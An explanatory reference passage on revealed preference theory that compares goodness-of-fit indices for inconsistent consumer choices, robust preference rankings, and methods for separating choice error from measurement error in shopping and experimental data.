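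- The Afriat index is the smallest share by which the analyst must cut every budget to remove the contradiction. A cut of 12.5% leaves $10.50 a week. Below that, the shopper could no longer afford (3, 4.5) in week 1, so the index is 12.5%.
- The Varian index allows a different cut for each purchase and combines the cuts, for example by adding them. Here only week 1 needs one, again of 12.5%.
- The Houtman-Maks index is the number of purchases the analyst has to discard. Discarding either week is enough, so the index is 1.
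- The Swaps index measures how many affordable bundles were better than the chosen one. If (3, 4.5) is at least as good as (5, 2), then so is any bundle with more of both foods than (3, 4.5). In week 1, such bundles made up about 1.6% of everything the shopper could afford.
- The least squares index is the squared distance from the real purchases to the nearest consistent ones, with the budgets unchanged. The smallest repair is to week 2, where the shopper would have had to buy about 4 kilograms of each food.

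Another measure comes from de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Relaxed Optimization*. At the best affordable bundle, the quantity of lentils a shopper would just be willing to give up for another kilogram of rice equals the price of rice divided by the price of lentils. This is a first-order condition for the best choice. De Clippel and Rozen's index is the smallest ε for which some utility function satisfies

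*1 − ε ≤ (willingness to trade) / (price ratio) ≤ 1/(1 − ε)*

at every purchase and for every pair of goods. In week 1 rice cost twice as much as lentils. The two purchases would be consistent if the shopper had chosen that week as though rice cost just under 1.25 times as much. Since 1.25 is 62.5% of 2, the index is 37.5%.

De Clippel and Rozen compare ratios because a ratio, unlike the angle between two price lines, stays the same when a shop prices lentils by the gram instead of the kilogram. Their index can also be interpreted without assuming a mistake about tastes, since the shopper may have chosen perfectly but had the wrong prices in mind, or someone may have recorded the prices wrongly.

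Which week looks like the mistake depends on the measure. Week 1 needs the smallest correction in money, since the rejected bundle would have saved only $1.50, but the shopper could have made the choices consistent by changing fewer kilograms of the week 2 bundle.

The Afriat index and de Clippel and Rozen's index can also disagree about which of two people is more consistent, even though the first never exceeds the second. De Clippel and Rozen computed both for 1,182 adults who had each divided money between two equally likely outcomes 25 times. The indices ranked about 15% of all pairs of people in opposite orders.

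### What the Afriat index says about waste

The Afriat index is the most common of these measures, and researchers often describe it as the share of income a person wasted. Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies the person could have got the same benefit for less, but no utility function fits the choices, so the benefit is undefined. The index also doesn't measure what the shopper could have saved on the same food. If the shopper had bought each bundle in the other week, they would have spent $19.50 instead of $24, almost 19% less.

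Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index more carefully. Whatever continuous, increasing utility function the analyst assumes, in at least one week the shopper could have reached the same utility for about 12.5% less. Under some of these functions, no week offered a materially larger saving. The index therefore caps the overspending in the worst purchase, like ε*, but as a share of the bill.

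Like ε*, the Afriat index does not reflect how often a person errs. In one of Echenique's examples, Alice and Bob each switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Both have an Afriat index of 20%, although a single set of tastes explains almost everything Alice does.

### No index is both continuous and accurate

An analyst would like an index to be accurate, meaning that it equals zero only when some continuous, increasing utility function fits the data exactly. The analyst would also like it to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the data never changes the index much. Chen and colleagues prove that no index can be both accurate and continuous.

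Their example is the shopper from the start of this reference, who bought (4, 4) when rice cost $2 and lentils $1, and (2, 5) when the prices were reversed. Swapping a little rice for lentils in week 1 makes these purchases consistent, however small the swap, so an accurate index must then be zero. As the swap shrinks, the week 1 bundle approaches (4, 4), so a continuous index must also be zero for the original purchases. But the original purchases violate GARP, so an accurate index must be positive for them.

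The difficulty arises because (4, 4) cost exactly as much in week 2 as the bundle the shopper bought. Chen and colleagues call a cycle weak if it contains at least one such tie, and strong if every rejected bundle in it was strictly cheaper. They prove that if all the cycles in a dataset are weak, arbitrarily small changes to the bundles can make it consistent, so a continuous index must be zero for that dataset.

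The Afriat, Varian, Swaps and least squares indices are continuous, so they give the (4, 4) shopper a perfect score. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) also warns that the critical cost efficiency index can equal one when GARP fails. The Houtman-Maks index is accurate but jumps from 0 to 1 when the bundle reaches (4, 4). The money pump index is based on what a trader could extract from the shopper. It jumps from zero to a positive value because the trader can now make $3.

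If one of the four continuous indices is zero, the data are either consistent or an arbitrarily small change away from consistency, a property Chen and colleagues call essential accuracy. This is reassuring when the quantities are rounded, since no analyst could tell the two cases apart. But these indices give a shopper with fifty weak cycles the same score as a shopper with none. When many households are close to a tie, the result of a study on whether richer households choose more consistently could depend on which kind of index it used.

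Dziewulski (2021), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, offers a way to understand weak cycles by letting a person choose any option whose utility is not significantly lower than that of any alternative, with a threshold that can vary between alternatives. Large enough thresholds would make any choice consistent with the model, so the analyst can add the assumption that the person never picks a bundle when one with more of every good is available. The person may then be unable to tell similar bundles apart, but their choices cannot form a cycle of strict preference. The model therefore allows the (4, 4) shopper's choices but not those of the shopper who bought (5, 2) and (3, 4.5), because each of those two purchases reveals a strict preference over the other.

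The dollar error ε* avoids the conflict between accuracy and continuity. Quasilinear utility fits none of these datasets, so ε* is $1.50 for the (4, 4) shopper and almost $1.50 for the nearby bundles. Chen and colleagues show that an index can be both continuous and accurate exactly when the limit of any sequence of datasets that fit the model also fits it. Quasilinear utility has this property because its conditions are inequalities that allow ties.

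Homothetic utility also has the property. Under homothetic utility, multiplying two bundles by the same number never changes which is better. An analyst who assumes it can allow for income effects and still have a continuous, accurate index. But this assumption is also strong, because it implies that someone whose income doubles while prices stay the same buys exactly twice as much of everything, which is rarely true of staples such as rice.

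### Why no utility function fits best

When choices are inconsistent, there is usually no best-fitting utility function with which to rank the options. Each index measures fit by a loss, such as the smallest cut in budgets that would make every purchase the best affordable one under a given utility function. The index is the greatest lower bound on this loss over all continuous, increasing functions, and usually no function reaches that bound.

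For the (4, 4) shopper, the Afriat index is zero, so a best-fitting function would have to have no loss at all. There are two possibilities:

- If (2, 5) is at least as good as (4, 4), then in week 1 the shopper spent $12 when $9 would have bought something as good. The loss is at least 25%.
- If (4, 4) is strictly better than (2, 5), then so is a bundle with slightly less food than (4, 4), because utility is continuous. That bundle costs a little less than $12 in week 2, so the loss is positive.

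An analyst can make the loss in the second case as small as they like by reducing how much better (4, 4) is. But the loss never reaches zero, so it has no minimum.

The problem also arises when mistakes are large. For the shopper who bought (5, 2) and (3, 4.5), the smallest loss, 12.5%, would require (3, 4.5) to be strictly better than (5, 2). Some slightly smaller bundle would then also be better than (5, 2) and cost less than $10.50 in week 1, so the loss would exceed 12.5%. Chen and colleagues prove that under the Varian, Swaps and least squares measures, no dataset that violates GARP has a best-fitting function. Under the Afriat measure, such datasets rarely have one.

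The Houtman-Maks measure always has best-fitting functions, since it only counts discarded purchases. For a two-week shopper, any function that fits either week is among the best, but these functions differ in how they rank almost any two options.

### Rankings that survive

Chen and colleagues' solution is to look at all the functions that fit well enough. Let *Q(U)* be the loss of a utility function *U*. The shopper robustly prefers bundle *a* to bundle *b* if there is some function *Ũ* such that

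*U(a) ≥ U(b)* for every *U* with *Q(U) ≤ Q(Ũ)*.

The shopper robustly prefers *a* to *b* if there is a standard of fit that at least one utility function meets, and every function that meets it ranks *a* at least as high as *b*. If best-fitting functions exist, this means that all of them rank *a* at least as high as *b*. Otherwise, functions that rank *b* strictly higher can come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit.

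Nobody can check every utility function, but for the Afriat index the analyst needs only the prices and bundles:

1. Find the critical efficiency level *e**, which is one minus the Afriat index. For each pair of purchases, divide the cost of one bundle at the other's prices by the amount the shopper spent at those prices, and keep the results that are at most 1. With *T* purchases there are at most *T*² values to try. At a level *e*, the bundle *xₜ* strictly beats a bundle *x* if *e* times the bill *pₜ·xₜ* is greater than *pₜ·x*. The critical level is the largest value at which these strict comparisons form no cycle.
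2. Draw an arrow from each purchased bundle to every bundle it strictly beats at *e**. If the data satisfy GARP at that level, draw arrows for ties as well. Also draw an arrow from any bundle to each one that has no more of any good.
3. Follow the arrows. The shopper robustly prefers *a* to *b* exactly when some path leads from *a* to *b*. Collecting all such paths is called taking the transitive closure, and standard algorithms do it quickly.

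For the shopper who bought (5, 2) and (3, 4.5), the values to try are 1, 0.875 and 0.75. At 1, each bundle beats the other, so there is a cycle. At 0.875, each budget falls to $10.50. The week 1 purchase no longer beats (3, 4.5), which cost exactly $10.50, but the week 2 purchase still beats (5, 2), which cost $9. So *e** is 0.875, and the shopper robustly prefers (3, 4.5) to (5, 2).

The arrows also cover bundles the shopper never bought. For example, the shopper robustly prefers (3.5, 5) to (5, 2) because (3.5, 5) has more of both foods than (3, 4.5). But many pairs remain unranked, such as (5, 3) and (3, 4.5), or (4, 4) and (5, 2), because no path connects them in either direction.

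Chen and colleagues have to solve mixed-integer programs, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, to compute the Varian and Houtman-Maks indices. Crawford and Pless point out that no known algorithm for the main alternatives to the Afriat index is guaranteed to run in time that grows only polynomially with the data. Computing the Houtman-Maks index is NP-hard, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of difficult problems. The Afriat index is so popular partly because it is easy to compute.

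### Different indices, different rankings

Robust preference depends on the index. Chen and colleagues' second example adds a third bundle, such as (3, 6), to the purchases of (4, 4) and (2, 5). This bundle cost exactly $12 in week 1 and has more of both foods than (2, 5), so every index ranks it above (2, 5). The indices differ on the other two pairs.

| Index | (4, 4) and (2, 5) | (3, 6) and (4, 4) |
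|---|---|---|
| Afriat | (4, 4) preferred | No ranking |
| Least squares | No ranking | (3, 6) preferred |
| Houtman-Maks | No ranking | No ranking |

The Afriat index keeps only strict comparisons, and the only one between purchases is from week 1, when the shopper chose (4, 4) over the cheaper (2, 5). Under least squares, a function that fits well must exactly explain purchases very close to the real ones. In week 2 the shopper chose something close to (2, 5) over (4, 4). Since (3, 6) has more of both foods than anything close to (2, 5), it must be better than (4, 4). Houtman-Maks lets the analyst discard either week, and the remaining data don't determine the ranking of either pair.

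These answers don't contradict one another, but the indices can also give opposite rankings. For the shopper who bought (5, 2) and (3, 4.5), adding 100 grams of each food to the week 1 bundle makes (5.1, 2.1). That bundle would have cost $9.30 in week 2, so under the Afriat index the shopper robustly prefers (3, 4.5) to it. Under least squares, the week 2 purchase was the mistake and the week 1 purchase was nearly right. The shopper then chose something very close to (5, 2) in week 1 when (3, 4.5) was cheaper, so (5.1, 2.1) must be better than (3, 4.5).

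To resolve this disagreement, the analyst needs a reason to think that people's mistakes are small in money or small in kilograms, which more careful calculation can't provide. Mistakes are small in money when a shopper watches the bill but pays little attention to what goes in the basket, and small in kilograms when the shopper plans the meals but misjudges quantities.

### Compensation for drinking less soda

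Chen and colleagues used robust preference to ask how much more of other drinks, such as fruit juice, would compensate a household that had to drink 25% less soda. The answer is a quantity of drinks, so they didn't need a money scale for utility.

The data came from the market research firm dunnhumby and cover about 2.6 million purchases by 2,500 US households over two years. Chen and colleagues grouped all non-alcoholic drinks into two goods, soda and everything else, and purchases into two-week periods. They kept 267 households that bought soda regularly, after removing a small number with very inconsistent choices. Only 16 of the 267 passed GARP. On average, the 267 households spent $8.03 on soda and $14.35 on other drinks per period.

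For each household, they took the bundle with the median amount of soda, cut the soda by a quarter and raised the other drinks by a percentage *k*. They then looked for two values of *k*: the weak compensation level, below which the household robustly prefers its original bundle, and the strong compensation level, above which it robustly prefers the new one. Between these levels, the purchases don't determine which bundle the household prefers.

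| Varian index | Weak compensation level | Strong compensation level |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 5% | 29% |
| Median | 10% | 63% |
| 75th percentile | 23% | 144% |

With 40% more of other drinks, about 40% of households robustly prefer the new bundle and about 10% robustly prefer the old one. The other half's purchases aren't enough to rank the two bundles.

These ranges are wide. At average spending, a quarter of a household's soda costs about $2. Increasing its other drinks by 10% costs about $1.40, and increasing them by 63% costs about $9. To be sure of compensating a typical household, an official might therefore have to give it drinks worth more than four times the soda it lost. The study also measures only what households would choose for themselves, so it leaves out any health benefit they ignore when shopping.

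The Varian index gave the tightest ranges. Its range lay strictly inside the Afriat range for about 92% of households. It was tighter than the Houtman-Maks range for about 20% of households, looser for 2% and identical for 77%.

The two-week shopper helps explain why the Varian index does better than the Afriat index. The Afriat index cuts every budget by 12.5% because of a problem in one week, so the week 2 purchase ranks above only bundles that cost less than $10.50. The Varian index leaves the week 2 budget unchanged, so the purchase ranks above every bundle that costs less than $12. For a household with 44 periods of data and a few bad ones, the Afriat index weakens the evidence from all 44.

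But a tighter range isn't necessarily more accurate. The Varian index is more precise because it treats most purchases as entirely correct, and a household may have made mistakes that don't conflict with its other purchases. The same problem made the dollar bounds at ε* look more precise than they were.

The choice of index mattered less here than the two-week examples might suggest. The Afriat and Houtman-Maks indices ranked households' consistency quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.44. But the strong compensation levels under the two indices had a correlation of 0.91, and the weak levels had a correlation of 0.79. Chen and colleagues did not compute compensation under least squares, the index that reversed the ranking for the two-week shopper.

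### Choosing a formula in advance

An analyst who needs a complete ranking can assume a formula for utility and estimate its parameters. One common formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, implies that a person spends a fixed share of the budget on each good. For rice and lentils, the only parameter to estimate is the share spent on rice.

*Parametric Recoverability of Preferences* (Halevy, Persitz and Zrill, 2018) proposes choosing the parameters that conflict least with the rankings revealed by the purchases. The usual method instead chooses the parameters whose predicted purchases are closest to the real ones. *Parametric Recovery Methods* (Halevy and Zrill, 2016) compares this usual method with a ranking-based one. The two methods differ much as the Afriat and least squares indices do. A predicted purchase can be far from the real one in kilograms even when the shopper barely prefers one to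 the other.

For the shopper who bought (5, 2) and (3, 4.5), the Cobb-Douglas function with the smallest Afriat loss spends about 56% of the budget on rice. Its loss is 19%, compared with 12.5% for the Afriat index. No increasing utility function could have a loss below 12.5%, so that part comes from the shopper's inconsistency, and the other 6.5 percentage points come from the formula. In an early version of their paper (2013), Halevy and colleagues prove that the fit of a formula divides into inconsistency and misspecification in this way. The analyst should try another formula if the misspecification is large, but no other formula will help much if the loss is mostly inconsistency.

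The formula ranks every pair of bundles, even when the purchases are ambiguous. For example, it ranks (5, 3) above (3, 4.5). The Afriat index leaves these bundles unranked, and under the Varian index the shopper robustly prefers (3, 4.5). An official who saw only the fitted function could not tell that its ranking depends on assuming fixed budget shares.

A wrong formula can still predict well. Halevy and colleagues found in their experiment that their method predicted people's choices significantly better than a standard distance-based method. Zrill (2024), in *(Non-)Parametric Recoverability of Preferences and Choice Prediction*, compared a popular model of choices about risk with bounds that assume no formula, and found that the model predicted almost as well. Because these results concern predictions in experiments, they give some support to using a formula to forecast sales, but much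 less to using it to decide which of two unfamiliar options leaves someone better off.

### When a small violation means a similar utility function

A low Afriat index shows that small cuts to the budgets remove the contradictions, but not that a well-behaved utility function is close to whatever guides the person's choices. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, prove results that guarantee this kind of closeness. They start from an axiom, such as the independence axiom of expected utility theory, and measure how far a person's preferences depart from it.

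The independence axiom requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. People often violate it. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most respondents preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. But most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, although these are the original options with the chances of winning divided by four. The violation may be small, since under a standard alternative to expected utility, with parameters estimated from other data, raising the 25% chance to 27% would reverse the second preference.

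Chambers and Echenique give each lottery a utility *u* equal to the chance of winning the best prize, rather than the worst, that the person finds equally attractive. The worst prize gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the person obeyed expected utility theory, the utility of a mixture of two lotteries would be the weighted average of their utilities. Suppose it always differs from that average by less than ε. Then there is an expected utility function *ℓ* such that, for any lottery with *k* ≥ 2 possible prizes,

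*|u − ℓ| < (k − 1)ε*.

If ε is 0.02, the two functions differ by less than 0.02 for a lottery with two prizes and by less than 0.04 for one with three. If an adviser used *ℓ* to choose among three-prize lotteries, the person would be less than 0.08 worse off on this scale than with the best choice, because *ℓ* could be too high for the chosen lottery and too low for the best one, by less than 0.04 each.

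The guarantee needs a fixed scale, because stretching both functions would otherwise make the gap between them arbitrarily large. Here the best and worst prizes set the scale. For bundles of goods, Chambers and Echenique instead define a bundle's utility as the number *c* such that *c* units of every good would be equally attractive. Suppose that blending two bundles, each at least as good as *c* kilograms of both foods, always gives a bundle at least as good as *c* kilograms minus 100 grams of each food. Then some utility function under which blending never hurts lies within 200 grams of the person's own. This scale allows for income effects, but a difference in kilograms doesn't show how much the person would pay.

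These results assume that the person can rank all the options without contradiction, even if the ranking slightly violates a further axiom. They do not apply to a shopper whose purchases form a cycle. No utility function *u* represents that shopper's choices, so there is nothing for a simpler function to approximate, and the analyst still has to decide which purchases to treat as mistakes.

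## Separating errors in the data from errors in the choice

A purchase that contradicts the others may not be the shopper's mistake. The shopper may have chosen well, and a clerk may then have written down the wrong weight or price. The bounds so far have taken every record as correct. Without that assumption, an analyst has three reasons to be unsure what a shopper wants:

- The shopper never faced the prices that would have revealed some of their preferences.
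- The shopper may have bought something other than the best option, which is choice error.
- The record may differ from what the shopper really bought or paid, which is data error.

### Where the width of a range comes from

Two purchases, *xʳ* at prices *pʳ* and *xˢ* at prices *pˢ*, put *u(xˢ) − u(xʳ)* between *pˢ·(xˢ − xʳ) − ε* and *pʳ·(xˢ − xʳ) + ε*. The width of that range is

*(pʳ − pˢ)·(xˢ − xʳ) + 2ε*.

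If the shopper bought 4 kilograms of rice at $2 and 10 kilograms at $1, the extra 6 kilograms are worth between $6 and $12 when ε is zero, and between $5 and $13 when ε is $1. The first term accounts for $6 of the width, and would remain even if the shopper had chosen perfectly, because the data include no choices at prices between $1 and $2. The second term adds $2 for possible mistakes when ε is $1.

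More varied prices shrink the first term. If the shopper also bought 7 kilograms at $1.50, the range would narrow to $7.50–$10.50 at ε = 0, but only to $5.50–$12.50 at ε = $1, because we must allow for error in the new purchase too. The second term shrinks only if the shopper chooses better, for example because the shop starts to display prices per kilogram.

The formula takes the recorded prices and quantities as given and has no term for data error. Despite its name, Allen and Rehbeck's measurement wedge is not data error, and a more accurate scale at the checkout would not reduce it.

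### If the 10 kilograms were really 9

Suppose the shopper chose perfectly and bought 9 kilograms at $1, but the clerk wrote down 10. The analyst still wants to know how much better 10 kilograms is than 4. The table compares the range the analyst would report with the range the true purchases support, assuming that more rice is never worse.

| Choice error allowed | Range from the record | Range from the true purchases |
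|---|---|---|
| None | $6 to $12 | $5 to $11 |
| Up to $1 | $5 to $13 | $4 to $13 |

In the first row, the fifth to ninth kilograms are together worth between $5 and $10. The tenth is worth at most $1, since the shopper declined it at that price. If all 6 kilograms are actually worth $5.50, the reported range of $6 to $12 is wrong, even though the shopper made no mistake. The clerk's error moved the range without widening it, so the analyst couldn't detect the error from the result.

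A larger ε can sometimes make up for an error in the record. If the shopper bought 9 kilograms at $1 per kilogram and the clerk wrote 10, an ε of $1 is enough, because the extra kilogram can't make the recorded purchase more than $1 worse for the shopper than the real one. But if the shopper bought 5 kilograms at $2 per kilogram and the clerk wrote 4, the missing kilogram could have been worth far more than $2 to the shopper, so no fixed ε is sure to cover the error.

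Wrong prices cause similar errors. If the shopper used a coupon and paid 90 cents a kilogram for the 10 kilograms, the lower bound should be $5.40, not $6. Aguiar and Kashaev (2017) say in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* that coupons the scanner missed may have affected the Stanford supermarket records. Part of the households' average ε* of $32 could therefore be money they never spent.

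Random errors in the recorded quantities tend to raise ε*. Suppose a shopper buys 5 kilograms at both $2 and $3, which fits quasilinear utility exactly, but a poor scale reads a kilogram too high or too low, with equal chances each time. One time in four, it reads low at $2 and high at $3, so the records show 4 and 6 kilograms and ε* is $1. Otherwise ε* is zero. The average ε* is therefore 25 cents, even though the shopper made no mistakes. Allen and Rehbeck prove that ε* is a convex function of the quantities, so errors averaging zero can raise the expected ε* but never lower it. This works against the tendency of ε* to understate the shopper's worst mistake, and an analyst who sees only ε* can't tell which effect is larger.

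Better records reduce data error. Averaging also helps if the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. The average of four readings of the same bag then has half the typical error of a single reading. Averaging doesn't remove the upward bias introduced by a clerk who always rounds up.

### Varian's test with a known error

In 1985 Varian proposed a way to check whether data error alone could explain a set of inconsistent purchases. As Varian later summarised it, the analyst looks for the consistent dataset nearest to the recorded one. The test assumes that the prices are exact and that each recorded quantity equals the true one plus a random error. The errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known variance *σ²*. The test statistic is

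*S = the smallest value of Σ(zₜ − xₜ)² / σ²*,

where the *xₜ* are the recorded quantities and the *zₜ* can be any quantities that fit the model.

If the shopper chose perfectly, the true purchases form a consistent dataset, so the nearest consistent dataset is at least as close to the records as the true purchases are. *S* is therefore at most the sum of the squared true errors divided by *σ²*. This scaled sum follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each recorded quantity. An analyst who rejects the model only when *S* exceeds the distribution's 95th percentile will wrongly reject a perfect chooser at most 5% of the time.

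The same steps work for the three rice purchases and quasilinear utility. The records show 10 kilograms at $1, 4 at $2 and 6 at $3. The nearest consistent quantities are 10, 5 and 5. The last two each differ from the records by 1 kilogram, so *S* is 2/*σ²*. With three quantities, the 95% point is 7.81. If the typical error *σ* is 0.5 kilograms, *S* is 8 and the analyst rejects the model. If *σ* is 0.6 kilograms, *S* is 5.6 and errors in the records could explain the inconsistency.

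Analysts seldom know *σ*, but they can calculate the value at which the verdict changes, which here is about 506 grams. A shop's scale is very unlikely to be that inaccurate, but a shopper recalling last month's purchases could easily be off by half a kilogram.

The form of the error matters as well as its size. Hjertstrand (2013), in *A Simple Method to Account for Measurement Errors in Revealed Preference Tests*, extended such tests to cover both classical and Berkson errors. In a classical error, the recorded value varies randomly around the true value, as with a poor scale, while in a Berkson error the true value varies around the recorded one. The gasoline survey may have Berkson errors because it assigns every household its county's average price, while individual drivers pay more or less.

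### A test that needs only an average

Aguiar and Kashaev wanted a test that didn't require the analyst to know the distribution of the errors. The errors still need some restriction, because if they are unrestricted, the analyst can always claim that the true purchases were consistent. Their test uses a centring condition, which requires the errors to average out in a specified way across a population. For example, people may misreport their rice purchases by any amount, as long as the average report is correct.

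Suppose a thousand shoppers with quasilinear utility all reported buying 4 kilograms at $2 and 6 kilograms at $3. If the reports are right on average, the shoppers really did buy an average of 4 and then 6 kilograms. But a shopper who chooses perfectly never buys more at a higher price, so reporting errors that average to zero can't explain the data, whatever their distribution. Now suppose half the shoppers reported 4 and then 6, and the other half reported 6 and then 4. Everyone could have bought 5 kilograms both times, with errors that cancel out, so these data are consistent with perfect choice.

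With real data, the test takes four steps:

1. For each person, find the patterns of error that would make their true purchases fit the model, using inequalities like Afriat's.
2. Give those patterns weights and calculate the average error over everyone.
3. Adjust the weights to bring the average as close as possible to what the centring condition requires. A result by Susanne Schennach means that the analyst has to try only one family of weights, with one adjustable number per condition, instead of every possible distribution.
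4. Reject the model if the remaining gap is too large to be due to sampling, again using a chi-squared distribution.

The verdict concerns the whole population. It doesn't identify which people chose badly.

A centring condition can also be very permissive. When everyone faces the same prices and has quasilinear utility, requiring the quantity errors to average zero only requires the average purchases to fit the model. If they do, everyone could have bought the average bundle, with all the differences between people due to recording errors. The average purchases of the 494 supermarket households fit exactly, so this test can't rule out that every household chose perfectly and the scanner made implausibly large errors. Aguiar and Kashaev acknowledge that a centring condition may restrict too little, and they propose collecting more information about the errors.

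### Spanish singles and couples

Aguiar and Kashaev first applied the test to a Spanish survey that recorded each household's spending in 17 categories for four consecutive quarters between 1985 and 1997. They tested exponential discounting, a model in which a household values each quarter's consumption at a constant fraction of the previous quarter's. If that fraction is one, the inequalities are the same as for quasilinear utility, with prices adjusted for interest.

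The survey recorded spending, not quantities, so researchers estimate quantities by dividing spending by an official price index. If a household spent $12 on rice at $3 a kilogram and the index put the price at $2, the data would show 6 kilograms instead of 4. Aguiar and Kashaev treated the price index as accurate and assumed only that households reported their total spending correctly on average, so a household could still overstate its food spending and understate its clothing spending. To support this assumption, they cite comparisons of Danish and Swedish surveys with official registers, which found that average spending matched, but no such check exists for Spanish spending.

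| | Households | Share failing the exact test | Test statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singles | 185 | 84.3% | 6.5 | 0.17 |
| Couples | 2,004 | 89.8% | 71.0 | Below 10⁻¹² |

The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least this large if the model and the centring condition are both true. At the 5% level, the singles pass and the couples fail, although the exact test found the two groups almost equally inconsistent. The exact test is unreliable when records contain errors. It rejected 79.4% of households in a simulation where all of them followed the model but the data contained errors.

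Aguiar and Kashaev suggest that couples fail because they combine two people's preferences. Two partners who each discount the future consistently, but at different rates, can make inconsistent plans together. A model that gives each partner a separate discount rate passed. Sample size may also have contributed, because a test on 2,004 households can detect smaller departures than one on 185.

The result also depends on the centring condition. When Aguiar and Kashaev instead required the errors in each quantity to average zero, they strongly rejected exponential discounting.

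Rejecting the model doesn't show that couples lose much by their choices. Varian argued in 1990 that economists should ask whether a departure from the best choice is economically significant, because with enough data a statistical test will reject the model even for people who choose almost perfectly. ε* measures a loss in dollars, but it includes whatever part of the inconsistency comes from bad records.

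### Wrong prices or a slip of the hand

The second application used an experiment by David Ahn and colleagues (2014), in which 154 people each made 50 choices. Each time, they divided a budget among three assets, only one of which would pay out, by selecting a point on a graph with a mouse or the arrow keys. Only 13% passed the exact test of utility maximisation.

Aguiar and Kashaev considered two explanations. Under price misperception, people chose the best bundle for prices they had misread, but their readings were right on average. Under trembling-hand error, they read the prices correctly and knew what they wanted, but chose a slightly different point, with errors that averaged zero. Each explanation imposes 150 centring conditions, one for each asset in each choice, and the test rejects the model if the statistic exceeds 179.6.

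The test did not reject utility maximisation when errors were modelled as misperceived prices (statistic 17.9), but rejected it when they were modelled as trembling hands (299.1). Aguiar and Kashaev conclude that misperception is most likely the main source of error in this kind of experiment.

The evidence against trembling as the only explanation is stronger than the evidence for misperception. A statistic of 17.9 is so far below the threshold that unbiased misperception could probably explain much more erratic choices. When utility is smooth and concave, almost any bundle is the best one at some set of prices, so an analyst can explain nearly any poor choice as the best choice at misread prices. The only limit is that the misreadings must average out. People who settled for a good enough point might also pass this test.

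### The same records with different explanations

Aguiar and Kashaev treat both misperception and trembling as measurement errors, because they want to know what people intended to choose. This makes sense when the goal is to learn a person's tastes. But participants were paid according to the point they actually selected, so a slip of the mouse could cost them money, and it counts as a choice error when the goal is to measure how much people lose by choosing badly.

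The second recorded rice purchase was 4 kilograms at $2, and the third was 6 kilograms at $3. What we can infer from them depends heavily on whether the error is in the data or in the choice.

| What happened | Value of the fifth and sixth kilograms |
|---|---|
| The records are right, and each choice fell short by at most $1 | Exactly $5 |
| The shopper mixed up the two prices | $4 to $6 |
| The clerk mixed up the two prices | $4 to $6 |
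| The shopper bought 5 kg both times, and the scale was wrong | At least $3, with no upper limit |

The last row assumes that more rice is never worse. The analyst can't choose among the four explanations by studying the inconsistency, because all of them produce the same records.

The second and third explanations imply the same tastes but different losses. A shopper who mixed up the prices lost $2 over the two purchases. If the clerk mixed up the prices, the shopper lost nothing. Clearer price labels would save the first shopper $2 and do nothing for the second.

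Allen and Rehbeck can predict quantities without explaining why the model doesn't fit the data exactly, as long as it fits equally badly at the new prices. To make statements about welfare, they have to choose an explanation, and they attribute the misfit to satisficing.

Repeated measurements and purchases would help to separate data error from variation in the shopper's choices. If two people independently weigh the same bag of rice, any difference between their readings is data error. When a shopper buys rice twice at the same price, the recorded quantities can also differ because the shopper chose differently. Suppose readings of one bag have a standard deviation of 0.3 kilograms, and recorded purchases at the same price have one of 0.5. If the two sources of variation are independent, their variances add, so the purchases themselves have a standard deviation of √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4 kilograms.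 This variation needn't be a mistake, since a shopper who likes two quantities equally well may buy either. Repetition also can't reveal a misreading that the shopper makes every time.

Validation data let researchers compare records, or people's actions, with a known truth. Vered Kurtz-David and colleagues (2019) asked people to click on a marked target on a budget line, so any miss was a slip of the hand. A separate task asked people to find a point on the line from its coordinates. Aguiar and Kashaev analysed these data and found almost no evidence of bias in either task, which supports their centring conditions, but the tasks had only 23 and 25 participants, so a modest bias could have gone unnoticed. The second task is also only indirect evidence of how people perceive prices, because it tested how they read positions on a graph.

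Researchers have checked scanner data from Nielsen's Homescan panel, whose members record their own shopping, against a shop's own records. About 90% of the quantities matched exactly, but only about half of the prices did, partly because Nielsen sometimes filled in the shop's standard price and missed the discount. Analysts using such data should therefore worry more about the prices than the quantities.

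### Putting estimated quantities into the bounds

An analyst with a sample of households may want bounds for the average household. The simplest approach, plug-in estimation, uses the sample averages as if they were the true quantities. As the sample grows and these averages approach the true quantities, the estimated bounds approach the true bounds. Allen and Rehbeck prove this for predicted quantities and for the welfare effects of price changes, provided that the bounds are finite and the prices are exact. The analyst can recalculate ε* from each new set of estimates, because a small change in the quantities changes both ε* and the bounds only slightly.

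For example, suppose the average household actually buys 10 kilograms at $1 per kilogram and 4 kilograms at $2. If there is no choice error, a price rise from $1 to $2 costs the household between $4 and $10. A sample with averages of 10.2 and 4.1 kilograms gives a similar range, $4.10 to $10.20.

Plug-in estimation can fail completely for the utility difference between two fixed bundles. The analyst may want to know how much better 10 kilograms is than 4, but the estimated data contain 10.2 and 4.1. Because neither bundle is in the data, the analyst can't bound *u*(10) − *u*(4) from above or below without making assumptions about the shape of utility. There would still be no bounds with a sample of a million households, which might give 10.001 and 4.001.

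Knowing one quantity exactly gives one of the two bounds. If every household bought a standard 4-kilogram sack at $2, the analyst could estimate an upper bound on how much better 10 kilograms is. A lower bound would require the 10 kilograms to be exact too. Assuming that utility is increasing and concave often restores the missing bounds, but if the smallest quantity in the data is 4.1 kilograms, the last 100 grams could be worth any amount, so there is no limit on how much worse 4 kilograms might be.

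The method also requires the errors to disappear as the sample grows. That is reasonable for an average over many households but not for one household's records, which don't improve when other households join the survey. Aguiar and Kashaev therefore draw conclusions only about populations. To bound average demand at a new price, they test each possible value together with the model and keep the values they can't reject.

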